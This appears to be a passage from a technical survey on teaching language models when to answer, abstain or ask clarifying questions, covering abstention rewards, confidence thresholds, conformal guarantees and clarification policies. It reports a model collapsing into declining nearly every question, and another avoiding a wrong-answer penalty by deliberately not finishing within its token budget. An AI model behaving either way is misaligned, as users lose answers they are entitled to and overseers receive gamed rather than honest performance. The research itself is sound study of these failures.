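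AWA-RL addresses a more extreme failure, in which the model declines almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. When training started from the untrained search agent, an abstention reward of just 0.05 led it to decline 99.9% of questions. Under Chow's rule, it should decline only those it has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. Normalisation may be part of the reason, because in a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's normalised score is √7 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.9.

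AWA-RL first estimates the chance p of answering each training question correctly, using a model trained without abstention. The basic abstention reward is

1 − p^γ

with p never set below 0.05. The developer chooses γ, the "courage" factor. For p = 0.3, the reward is 0.7 at γ = 1, which favours abstaining, and about 0.21 at γ = 0.2, which favours answering. The break-even chance falls from 0.5 to about 0.25. If the model abstains more than expected across a batch, the program lowers the reward, to as little as −1, and if it abstains too rarely, the program raises it.

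The table gives averages over three question sets. A warm start means that the model first learned to search from 5,000 examples.

| Start | Abstention reward | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% |
| From scratch | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% |
| Warm | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| Warm | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| Warm | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% |

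Compared with no abstention reward, AWA-RL with a warm start gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right answers per 100 questions. It gave 4 more right answers than the fixed reward of 0.2, with about the same number of wrong ones. The warm start was enough by itself to prevent the total collapse, so the model's initial ability matters as well as the reward. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tested only this model. Estimating p also requires an extra pass over the training questions.

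### Whether adaptive rewards cure the cause

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who compared abstention methods at equal coverage, doubt that adaptive rewards fully solve the problem. They argue that methods like TIAR "cannot fully resolve" the collapse if Che and colleagues are right that the signals from the reward and the anchor vanish together. They also report that TruthRL's coverage barely changed when they retrained it with different abstention rewards, although the share of declined questions ranged from 15% to 34% in TruthRL's own tests.

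The formulas support part of this objection, because KARL, AWA-RL and TIAR cannot get a model to answer again once it has completely stopped. When every response in a group is an abstention, KARL and AWA-RL give them all the same reward, so their normalised scores are all zero. Even AWA-RL's lowest reward of −1 then has no effect on that question. TIAR makes no adjustment because it has no attempted answers to calculate p̂ from.

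But a method can help by preventing the collapse, even if it can't revive a collapsed model. Losses on hard questions push the model toward abstaining on everything, and the vanishing signal then keeps it there. KARL and AWA-RL reduce the incentive to abstain early on, which may keep the model from reaching the point where the signal vanishes. This is consistent with Che and colleagues' conclusion that changing the score or the way responses are compared could repair a collapse that resampling can't.

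Bottman and Oblomkov offer some evidence, from a different task, that prevention can work. Their model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. It could claim without proof that the conclusion followed and receive a guaranteed reward, or try to show that it didn't and receive a larger reward if a program accepted the demonstration. Trained from the start with rewards slightly below the break-even point, the model gave the honest verdict on at most 47% of the relevant cases after 160 steps. When they first trained it with more generous rewards and then cut them, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. Its skill had improved enough during the first phase to make honest attempts worthwhile.

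Applications that need a high threshold are harder. KARL and AWA-RL avoid excessive abstention partly by encouraging the model to answer questions it will often get wrong. At λ = 9, the model should decline any question it has less than a 0.9 chance of answering correctly, so an adaptive reward with this penalty would again favour abstaining on most difficult questions. A fair test would train models with these methods at high penalties, on a mixture like Che and colleagues', and check whether they still answered the questions they could answer reliably. The KARL, TIAR and AWA-RL papers don't include such a test, and Che and colleagues didn't try adaptive rewards on their mixture. Having the model report its confidence avoids this problem because the developer sets the threshold after training.

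## Deciding inside the model or with an outside threshold

A developer can set a threshold after training even if the model never learned to report its confidence. The model answers every question, a separate confidence estimator gives each answer a score s, and the software follows one rule:

show the answer if s ≥ τ; otherwise abstain

An outside threshold τ lets the system answer only when its confidence score is high enough, which Zhang and colleagues call selective answering. They argued for comparing methods at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. Raising τ lowers coverage, so one model can serve both a cautious application and a permissive one. A model trained with R-Tuning or TruthRL instead produces the abstention itself, and its coverage is hard to change after training.

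### Confidence estimators

Zhang and colleagues tested four estimators, which cover the main approaches.

| Estimator | Score | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer | None |
| Self-evaluation, or P(True) | Probability of "True" rather than "False" when a new prompt asks the model whether its answer is true | One short prompt |
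| Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning among ten more sampled answers | Ten more answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Probe | Chance of being right, which a simple classifier predicts from the model's hidden state at the end of the response | Almost none, but fitting it takes labelled answers |

To calculate semantic entropy, the software groups the sampled answers by meaning. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

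H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" If all ten samples are "Canberra", the entropy is 0. With eight "Canberra" and two "Sydney" it is 0.50, and with five of each it is 0.69. The software withholds answers with high entropy. However, ten samples of "Sydney" also give an entropy of 0, so this method misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that the size of this problem depends on the model. They compared semantic entropy with a probe that reads the model's hidden state after the question, before the model answers. The table shows each method's AUROC on TriviaQA, which is how often it ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5.

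| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |

Many of Qwen's answers had near-zero entropy whether they were right or wrong, but the probe could still separate some of the right ones from the wrong ones. Combining the probe's score with entropy generally gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than entropy alone, though not reliably on the hardest set of medical questions. On biomedical questions, entropy alone couldn't get Ministral's risk below 15% without withholding nearly every answer.

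Token probability has trouble with long answers because a model can word the same correct answer in many ways. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, compared it with a count of how many of ten samples agree with the model's main answer. On puzzles about a person's schedule, some of which drew long replies, both methods showed the user a wrong answer to about 8% of the questions, but the agreement count withheld 12% of the answers while token probability withheld 22%. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two did about equally well. Comparing every pair of samples takes many calls to the model, so the researchers also put all ten in one prompt and asked the model how many matched the main answer.

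### Answering ability and distinguishing ability

At a fixed coverage, a method can lower risk by giving better answers or by making better choices about which to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by comparing each question's outcome with the original model's answer:

wrong answers left = wrong at first − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

For example, suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong before abstention training. After training, it answers 700 questions and declines 300, including 240 that it first got wrong. Among the 700 it answers, it corrects 35 more errors than it introduces. That leaves 400 − 240 − 35 = 125 wrong answers, a risk of 125/700, or 17.9%.

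Zhang and colleagues call 35/700, or 5%, the model's answering ability A. Its distinguishing ability D is 240/300, or 80%. If c is the coverage and r₀ is the original model's risk when it answers everything, then

risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

An outside threshold can't change any answers, so its A is zero. If it withheld the same 240 wrong answers, it would leave 160 errors and a risk of 22.9%. To match the trained model, 275 of the 300 answers it withheld would have to be wrong.

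The researchers applied this breakdown to TruthRL, using two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. The models answered questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA without retrieved documents. The table averages results over the nine combinations of model and dataset, with each estimator's threshold set to match TruthRL's coverage.

| Method | Answering ability | Distinguishing ability |
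|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 | 59.47% |
| Self-evaluation | about 0 | 74.84% |
| Semantic entropy | about 0 | 84.64% |
| TruthRL | 5.07% | 84.29% |

TruthRL is much better than token probability at choosing which questions to decline, but no better than semantic entropy. It still has an advantage over semantic entropy because the model it trains is better at answering the questions. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, for example, TruthRL had a risk of 16.2% and semantic entropy had a risk of 22.1% at the same coverage, even though semantic entropy withheld slightly more of the wrong answers.

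The breakdown may overstate how well TruthRL chooses when to abstain. If the model learns an answer during training but still declines the question, the breakdown counts this as withholding a wrong answer.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, ordinary accuracy training should provide much of it. Zhang and colleagues use accuracy training in TAPS, short for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They first train the model with a right-or-wrong reward, then add a confidence estimator and a threshold. If the estimator is a probe, they fit it to the newly trained model's answers.

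Each row of the table shows average risk across the nine combinations at the coverage of the method in the first column. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different abstention rewards.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model with probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
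|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 25.53% | 22.55% |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.37% | 27.27% | 25.96% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than an outside threshold applied to the original model without accuracy training. TruthRL was harder to beat, but TAPS with a probe had a mean risk 1.5 points lower and won 17 of 27 comparisons against it.

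That lead depends on Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model tested, where TAPS with a probe won all nine comparisons by 5.05 points on average. On the two instruction-tuned models, it won only 8 of 18, and its mean risk was 0.30 points higher than TruthRL's, or 0.94 points higher when it used semantic entropy instead of a probe. The 27 comparisons also overlap, because each TAPS model is compared with three versions of TruthRL on the same questions. TAPS therefore looks roughly equal to TruthRL on the instruction-tuned models and better on the reasoning model.

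Accuracy training can weaken the model's own signs of doubt. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination, but on Llama-3.1-8B it often made token probability, self-evaluation and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers. The probe was less affected, probably because the researchers refitted it. The area under the risk–coverage curve still improved in 28 of 36 cases.

The clearer advantage of TAPS is control over coverage, the share of questions a model answers. With TruthRL, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the TriviaQA questions at abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, although a higher reward should make a model decline more questions. Coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards in eight of the nine combinations.

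Zhang and colleagues also tried lower abstention rewards with Qwen2.5-7B. At −1, an abstention is penalized as much as a wrong answer, and the model answered almost everything. At −0.9, the model should decline only questions it has less than a 5% chance of getting right, but coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further changed little. TruthRL's own tests, which supplied web pages, showed a wider spread, so the lack of control may depend on the setup.

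A developer can add a probe to a TruthRL model, but the probe can only lower coverage, because the model gives no answer to the questions it declines. On Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes had lower risk than TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, but TAPS did better near TruthRL's normal coverage. The combination may therefore suit an application that needs only a few very reliable answers.

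### A learned selector on familiar and unfamiliar questions

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on Qwen3-14B. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, where τ is Chow's threshold. These are the usual penalty rule's scores divided by 1 + λ.

They compared three approaches:

- **A trained policy.** Reinforcement learning taught the model to answer or write "IDK", with the threshold stated in the prompt.
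- **A calibrated filter.** The original model evaluated its own answer, and a formula fitted on 500 questions turned the result into a probability.
- **A learned selector.** A separately trained add-on to the model judged the same answers, after training on 8,000 answers with labels for right and wrong.

The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in training the policy. The policy shown is the best of four versions. All training and calibration used TriviaQA, so the Natural Questions results measure transfer to another dataset.

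| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Risk | Natural Questions score | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Trained policy | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Calibrated filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
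| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer mistakes. Most of the extra coverage came from the 0.85 threshold, where the filter showed only two answers out of 2,000. The comparison at 0.65 is more informative because both methods answered about 40% of the questions. The filter's risk was 23.0% and the selector's was 16.2%, so the selector was better at choosing which answers to show. Using the selector's 8,000 labels to fit a new formula to the filter's score did not improve the results, so the selector must have learned information that the score doesn't contain.

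The comparison is weaker evidence about the trained policy, because the policy's results varied across three training runs and none of the changes that Terven and colleagues made to its training had a consistent effect. They also trained it on only 504 questions, while the selector had 2,000. They point out that if every sampled response to a question is an answer, the threshold τ subtracts the same amount from each reward, so it has no effect when training compares the rewards.

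On Natural Questions, every method did worse than always abstaining. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but too many wrong answers passed the thresholds. Refitting the probabilities on Natural Questions might have helped, though Terven and colleagues didn't try it. Strict grading also explains part of the shortfall. They checked 150 responses by hand and found 40 correct ones that exact matching had marked wrong. Correcting these grades raised the selector's score to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was worse than abstaining.

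### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold that worked on past questions might let through more errors on new ones. Conformal methods choose the threshold so that the expected error rate has a provable limit α. The procedure that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use has three steps:

1. Run the model and the estimator on n calibration questions with known answers.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers W that it would show.
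3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The chance that a new question gets a wrong answer is then at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets and new questions. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question are equally likely to appear in any order. This holds if they all come independently from the same source. The guarantee holds even if the estimator is inaccurate, but a poor estimator will make the system withhold more right answers.

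In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) give an example with 300 calibration problems and a limit of 6.5%. At most 18 wrong answers can pass, because (18 + 1)/(300 + 1) is 6.3% and (19 + 1)/(300 + 1) is 6.6%.

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, so the share of shown answers that are wrong can be much higher. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard maths problems, Chen and Li's system showed right answers to 16.7% of the problems and wrong answers to 5.8%. The 5.8% is within the 6.5% limit, but about a quarter of the answers the system showed were wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the error rate for a particular threshold can exceed the limit. This happened on new problems in 8 of their 36 tests.

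Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the risk, defined as the share of shown answers that are wrong. For each threshold, their method calculates an upper confidence bound on this risk. Among the thresholds whose bound is at most α, it picks the one with the highest coverage. The true risk is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none.

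This is a stronger guarantee and requires more evidence. With a 10% risk limit, δ = 0.1 and ten candidate thresholds, Chen and Li calculate that a threshold needs at least 44 calibration answers with no errors. A system with a true risk of 10% would achieve that less than 1% of the time, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01, and 1% is δ divided by the number of thresholds.

Dong and Shinnou tested a 5% risk limit on TriviaQA. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 72% of the questions with a risk of 4.2%, but for Vicuna-7B, an older model, the method found no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 attempts. Their proof requires a fixed list of thresholds, with δ divided among them. In the experiments, they instead tried every score in the calibration data as a threshold without that correction, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the results.

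No choice of threshold can make up for a weak model. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a model gets a share μ of all questions wrong, limiting its risk to α means withholding at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. The model in the earlier example got 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. To bring its risk down to 10%, a perfect selector would have to withhold about 333 answers, all of them wrong, and a real one would have to withhold more.

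The guarantees also stop holding when the questions change. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and 14 of 16 such transfers broke the 10% limit. Adjusting the threshold as results came in still broke the limit in 14 cases. A stricter monitor never broke it, but it needed the correct answer to every question, including those where the model's answer was withheld. Chen and Li saw the same problem when they moved a threshold from one maths set to Omni-MATH. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the threshold withheld no answers, and up to 12.8% of the problems got a wrong answer.

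Chen and Li also calibrated several trained models in the same way to see which reward works best with an outside threshold. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems within about 4,000 tokens. The table shows its results per 100 test problems on DAPO, the dataset they trained it on.

| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Ran out of tokens | Right minus wrong after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
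| Right answers only | 41.4 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 26.8 |
| Penalty of 1 for wrong answers | 29.4 | 10.2 | 58.2 | 19.6 |
| Same penalty, plus an abstention action | 33.4 | 18.2 | 44.8 | 21.2 |

The penalty produced an unintended form of abstention. Running out of tokens scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1, so the model could avoid the penalty by not finishing. When Chen and Li added an abstention action, the model used it on only 0.6% of the problems. The model trained with the plain accuracy reward did best after calibration, which agrees with the TAPS results. On Omni-MATH, it scored only 2.5 points higher than the model with the abstention action, a difference that could be due to chance.

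### The case for abstaining inside the model

An outside threshold adds a second system to build and maintain. A probe needs labelled answers and access to the model's hidden states, which commercial interfaces usually don't provide, and developers may have to refit it whenever they retrain the model. Semantic entropy doesn't need labels or hidden states, but generating ten more answers per question takes a lot of compute. Self-evaluation takes less compute but was clearly worse at finding wrong answers in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

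A model that abstains by itself can also save computation by declining early, as Judge-Then-Solve did on incomplete questions. An outside estimator usually scores a finished answer, so the computation used to write that answer is wasted if the answer is withheld. Outside estimators can avoid some of this waste too. The probe that Phillips and colleagues used needs only the question, and the one in *Knowing When to Quit* can stop a solution partway.

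The model can also explain why it is declining, for instance by correcting a false premise, while a threshold can only hide the answer. Software could then ask the model for an explanation, but that would require another call.

The comparisons by Zhang, Terven, Chen and their co-authors don't measure this benefit, because all of their questions have known answers. An estimator that predicts whether an answer is right can't tell the user which detail is missing. A developer could combine the two designs by letting the model decline questions that are incomplete or rest on a false premise, and applying a threshold to the answers it gives. TAPS would need a different training reward for this, because its current one gives −1 to everything except a right answer, even a justified request for a missing detail.

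## Choosing between answering, asking and abstaining

A confidence threshold determines only whether the model shows an answer. If the model is unsure because the user's question is unclear, it can also ask what the user meant. Asking can turn a likely mistake into a right answer, but the user has to read the clarifying question and reply, and some users will give up instead. The usual scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts λ points for a wrong one. It can account for the burden on the user by also subtracting k points for each clarifying question.

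### A payoff rule with three actions

Suppose a question has several readings, each with a different answer. Let p be the probability that the user means the most likely reading, and let a be the probability that the model answers correctly once it knows the intended reading. The table gives the expected score of each action, with an example for λ = 1, k = 0.2 and two equally likely readings.

| Action | Expected score | a = 0.9 | a = 0.3 |
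|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | (1 + λ)pa − λ | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Ask, then answer | (1 + λ)a − λ − k | **0.6** | −0.6 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The model should ask if it would be right 90% of the time once it knew which meaning the user intended. If it would be right only 30% of the time even then, the user's reply wouldn't help enough, and the model should abstain without asking.

Asking beats abstaining when

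a > (λ + k) / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's threshold plus k/(1 + λ), so in the example it rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Asking beats answering immediately when

(1 + λ) × a × (1 − p) > k

With a = 0.9, the model should therefore ask unless one reading has a probability above about 89%.

A model may also know the answer for one reading but not the other. Because it can still abstain after the user replies, the value of asking is

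Σ pᵢ × max(0, (1 + λ)aᵢ − λ) − k

where the sum runs over the readings. If the model has a 0.9 chance of being right on one of two equally likely readings and 0.3 on the other, asking earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.2. If it had to answer after either reply, it would earn 0.

The rule assumes that one question is enough to identify the intended reading and that the user replies truthfully. It also assumes that the model has accurate values for p and a, and that an answer meant for one reading is never right for another. It uses the same k for every question, although a third question in a row probably annoys people more than the first. The rule also leaves out giving both answers at once, which would work well for the *Jungle Book* question.

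### Early systems that asked for clarification or a rephrase

Dialogue researchers compared asking with acting well before large language models. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (*When to Ask, When to Answer*, 2026) describe a 2000 proposal by Paek and Horvitz that a system should track the probability of each possible user intent and use expected utility to choose between acting and asking. Many systems used simpler rules. The dialogue engine in *DialPort* (2016), a project that connected spoken dialogue systems with real users, had a set of fallbacks for input it couldn't interpret, the simplest of which was "can you repeat that?"

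den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, gave a statistical rule for when to act, ask or request a rephrase. Their system works with assistants that match each message to one of a fixed list of intents, such as reporting a lost card. It uses a conformal method to build a set of plausible intents:

1. Run the classifier on calibration messages with known intents, and score each message as 1 minus the probability given to the true intent.
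2. Find the score that covers the desired share of these messages. With 99 messages and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new message, keep every intent whose own score is no higher than that.

For example, if the cutoff is 0.95, the set contains every intent with a probability of at least 0.05. On average, the set includes the true intent at least as often as the target requires, if new messages resemble the calibration messages.

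The action depends on how many intents are in the set. If there is one, the assistant acts on it. If there are two to seven, a language model writes a question that offers those options. If there are more than seven, the assistant asks the user to rephrase or passes them to a person. The limit of seven comes from psychological research on how many items people can hold in mind.

The table shows results on four of the seven datasets. The last row uses real messages in Dutch from a bank.

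| Dataset | True intent in the set | Acted at once | Average options in a question | Rephrase requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (air travel) | 99% | 98% | 2.5 | 0% |
| HWU64 (home assistant) | 95% | 82% | 2.8 | 1% |
| B77 (banking) | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
| Bank customers | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

On the public datasets, the assistant usually acted at once. Real customers' messages were much harder, and the assistant asked about most of them even though its target was only 90%.

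Counting intents is a rough substitute for the payoff rule because it ignores how likely each intent is. If two intents have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 and the cutoff is 0.95, the assistant asks. But at λ = 1 and k = 0.2, acting on the likelier intent has an expected payoff of 0.88, while asking has an expected payoff of at most 0.80.

Asking the user to rephrase is also a poor response to a message about something the assistant doesn't support, since no wording would help. When den Hengst and colleagues added such messages to one dataset, the ordinary settings rejected them very poorly, with an F1 score of 0.07. Tuning the settings on examples raised the score to 0.91, but would make the assistant ask more and longer questions in normal use. The researchers didn't test whether asking users to rephrase led them to write clearer messages.

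### Showing the user an interpretation

A system can show the user its interpretation of a request instead of asking an open question. In *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) built such a system for a digital assistant that turns requests into small programs. When the assistant has low confidence in a program, a second model describes the program in plain English, and the user accepts or rejects the description. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme argue that this takes less effort than rephrasing, since the user only has to read and choose, but they didn't measure effort.

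Their user study covered 100 programs with confidence below 0.6, spread evenly across ten confidence levels. Three people judged each description, and the majority decided. The table compares four policies on these 100 requests. Scores use λ = 1 and don't include any penalty for asking.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Not run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every program | 33 | 67 | 0 | −34 |
| Run only above a confidence threshold | 16 | 16 | 68 | 0 |
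| Confirm, then run the original program | 31 | 37 | 32 | −6 |
| Confirm, then run a new program made from the description | 40 | 28 | 32 | 12 |

Confirmation recovered almost all the right programs, but people also accepted 37 of the 67 wrong ones. Some wrong programs produced descriptions that sounded just like the request. Building a new program from the accepted description worked better, perhaps because the description had no typos or odd phrasing.

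Each of the 100 requests needed a confirmation, so a penalty of k points per confirmation lowers the total score by 100k points. At λ = 1, the last policy therefore beats the threshold only if k is below 0.12. A penalty that small seems plausible for a yes-or-no question, but k could exceed 0.12 for users who find the interruptions irritating.

Offering several descriptions didn't help. In a second study of 100 requests, people chose from a list 93 times and wrote their own version 7 times. Their choices corrected five wrong programs but made four correct ones wrong. Many of the options looked like paraphrases of each other but led to different programs, so a multiple-choice question only works if the user can see how the options differ.

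### Asking only when the model can use the reply

The payoff rule depends on what the model knows as well as on what the user left out. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of valid answers to a question, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model can give. Their policy depends on the second number:

| Valid answers the model can give | Action |
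|---|---|
| None | Abstain |
| One | Answer |
| Two or more | Ask a clarifying question |

To estimate this number, Tang and colleagues use a method called CircleClar, which needs only the model's text output:

1. Ask the model several times to list every plausible answer, and merge answers with the same meaning.
2. For each answer, have the model write a clarified version of the question that should lead to it.
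3. Put each clarified question to the model several times without showing it the answer.
4. Keep the original answer if it is the most common reply and appears often enough.

For the *Jungle Book* question, the model might list Sterling Holloway, Scarlett Johansson and Bill Murray. If it answers "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?" with "Scarlett Johansson", it keeps her as a possible answer. If the same question was meant to have Bill Murray as its answer, the model drops him because the answers don't match. That leaves Holloway and Johansson, so the model should ask which film the user means.

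Tang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a set of Google search queries with annotated interpretations, to see how well it recovers the answers a model can give. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of recovered answers that are valid with the share of valid answers that the method recovers.

| Model | Asked once to list all answers | CircleClar |
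|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.9 | 49.3 |

The check mainly removes invalid answers, so it helps less with a strong model that lists fewer of them. Across these and two other datasets, CircleClar scored best in 7 of 12 model-dataset combinations.

CircleClar also chose the right action more often than the alternative methods did in most settings. Telling a model the rule in a prompt brought little consistent improvement. But the test favours CircleClar, because Tang and colleagues defined the right action by whether the model could recover each known answer from a clarified question, and CircleClar performs a similar check.

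The policy differs from the payoff rule in two ways. It gives every reading equal weight, so it asks even when one reading is far more likely than the others. It also answers when the model can produce only one valid answer, even though the user may have meant something else. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly about the 2016 film, and can identify an older film but not its cast. If the user is equally likely to mean either film, answering about the 2016 film has an expected payoff of −0.1 at λ = 1, compared with 0.2 for asking first and abstaining if the user means the older film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count omits readings that a model can identify but can't answer. CircleClar can also keep a false answer if the model repeats it consistently.

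### Letting the model read its own samples

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the judgment to the model. Its method, belief-augmented generation, samples ten replies to a question and puts them in a new prompt, where the model interprets how they differ. The model should ask a clarifying question if the replies address different readings, abstain if they contradict each other about the facts, and answer if they mostly agree. It generates both the decision and the text for the user from this second prompt. After a clarifying question, the procedure can run again on the user's reply, with only answering and abstaining allowed.

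Baan and colleagues tested this on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, of which 58.5% were ambiguous. Gemini-2.5-Flash simulated a user who had one reading in mind and answered the model's questions. The table shows the share of answers that were right for that reading. "Clarified in advance" means the researchers gave the model an unambiguous version of the question, and "prompt only" means the model could ask or abstain but didn't see its samples. The last column uses the best of three prompts for each model.

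| Model | Ordinary answer | Clarified in advance | Prompt only | With samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 55.6% |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 33.7% | 34.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1% | 68.7% | 67.4% | 69.8% |

The last column shows large gains, but it excludes questions on which the model abstained and doesn't compare the methods at equal coverage. Baan and colleagues found that abstaining accounted for most of the improvement in the Qwen models, while for Gemini the three actions contributed more evenly.

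The second column shows how much a perfect clarification could help. It raised accuracy by 9.6 points for Gemini but only 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, because Qwen3-8B usually couldn't answer the clarified question correctly either. If all of these gains came from the ambiguous questions, then at λ = 1 it is worth asking for clarification on a typical ambiguous question with Gemini if the penalty for asking is below about 0.33 points. With Qwen3-8B, the penalty must be below 0.02 points, so a product that uses the smaller model should rarely ask.

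The samples helped the models more in recognising hard questions than in recognising ambiguous ones. The next table groups the questions by the action Qwen3-14B chose, with figures averaged over the three prompts.

| Action chosen | Accuracy of an ordinary answer | Share of questions that were ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 68.5% | 53.7% |
| Ask | 16.5% | 61.3% |
| Abstain | 12.2% | 53.8% |

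The model was good at choosing which questions to answer directly, but the questions it asked about were only slightly more ambiguous than average. Showing Gemini the samples lowered the ambiguous share of the questions it asked about from 76.7% with the prompt alone to 63.9%.

One cause is that models attribute their own mistakes to ambiguity that doesn't exist. If the samples name several actors for one role, the model may respond as if the film had several versions and ask which one the user means, even though only one exists. Such a question is better than a confident wrong answer, but the user can't answer it.

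The method requires ten samples and another prompt, and twice that if it runs again after a clarification. Asking for short samples made them up to ten times shorter with little loss of accuracy. However, short samples often leave out phrases like "the FIFA World Cup was in...", which show how the model interpreted the question and help it write a useful clarifying question.

### Policies that pay for each question

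By default, the models that Baan and colleagues tested asked or abstained on only about 3% of questions. A developer can train a model to ask more often, but should also penalize it for each question it asks so that it doesn't ask every time. Khebour and Krishnaswamy set up this trade-off in a shopping game. A customer refers to an item, for example by asking "What size is that jacket?", and the assistant has a list of the items they might mean. It can name an item or ask about an attribute such as brand, price or position in the shop. The assistant earns 1 point for a right choice and loses 1 for a wrong one. It can ask up to three questions and loses 0.1 for each. This scoring matches the three-action rule with λ = 1 and k = 0.1, except that the assistant can't abstain.

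With two equally likely items, guessing earns 0 on average. A question that separates them earns 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

An untrained Qwen2.5-7B model was bad at judging when to ask a question. It asked one in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and asked none in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases. Most of its questions were offers to do something else, such as adding an item to the cart. It scored 0.486 points on average, less than the 0.584 it would have scored by never asking.

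Khebour and Krishnaswamy first fine-tuned the model to imitate a program that was given the right item and always asked the most useful question, which raised the average to 0.938. In their own method, BACE, the fine-tuned model writes both a question and an answer, and a small trained chooser estimates the expected reward of each and picks the better one. The chooser's input also includes the items that still fit the customer's replies. Reinforcement learning changes only the chooser, so a bad decision to ask doesn't alter how the model words its questions.

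BACE scored 0.940, about the same as imitation. The table shows how often each method chose the right item after asking exactly as many questions as the program needed. GRPO (the training method behind TruthRL) and ArCHer (another reinforcement-learning method) also started from the fine-tuned model.

| Method | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.9% | 47.9% |
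| GRPO | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 85.3% | 56.2% |

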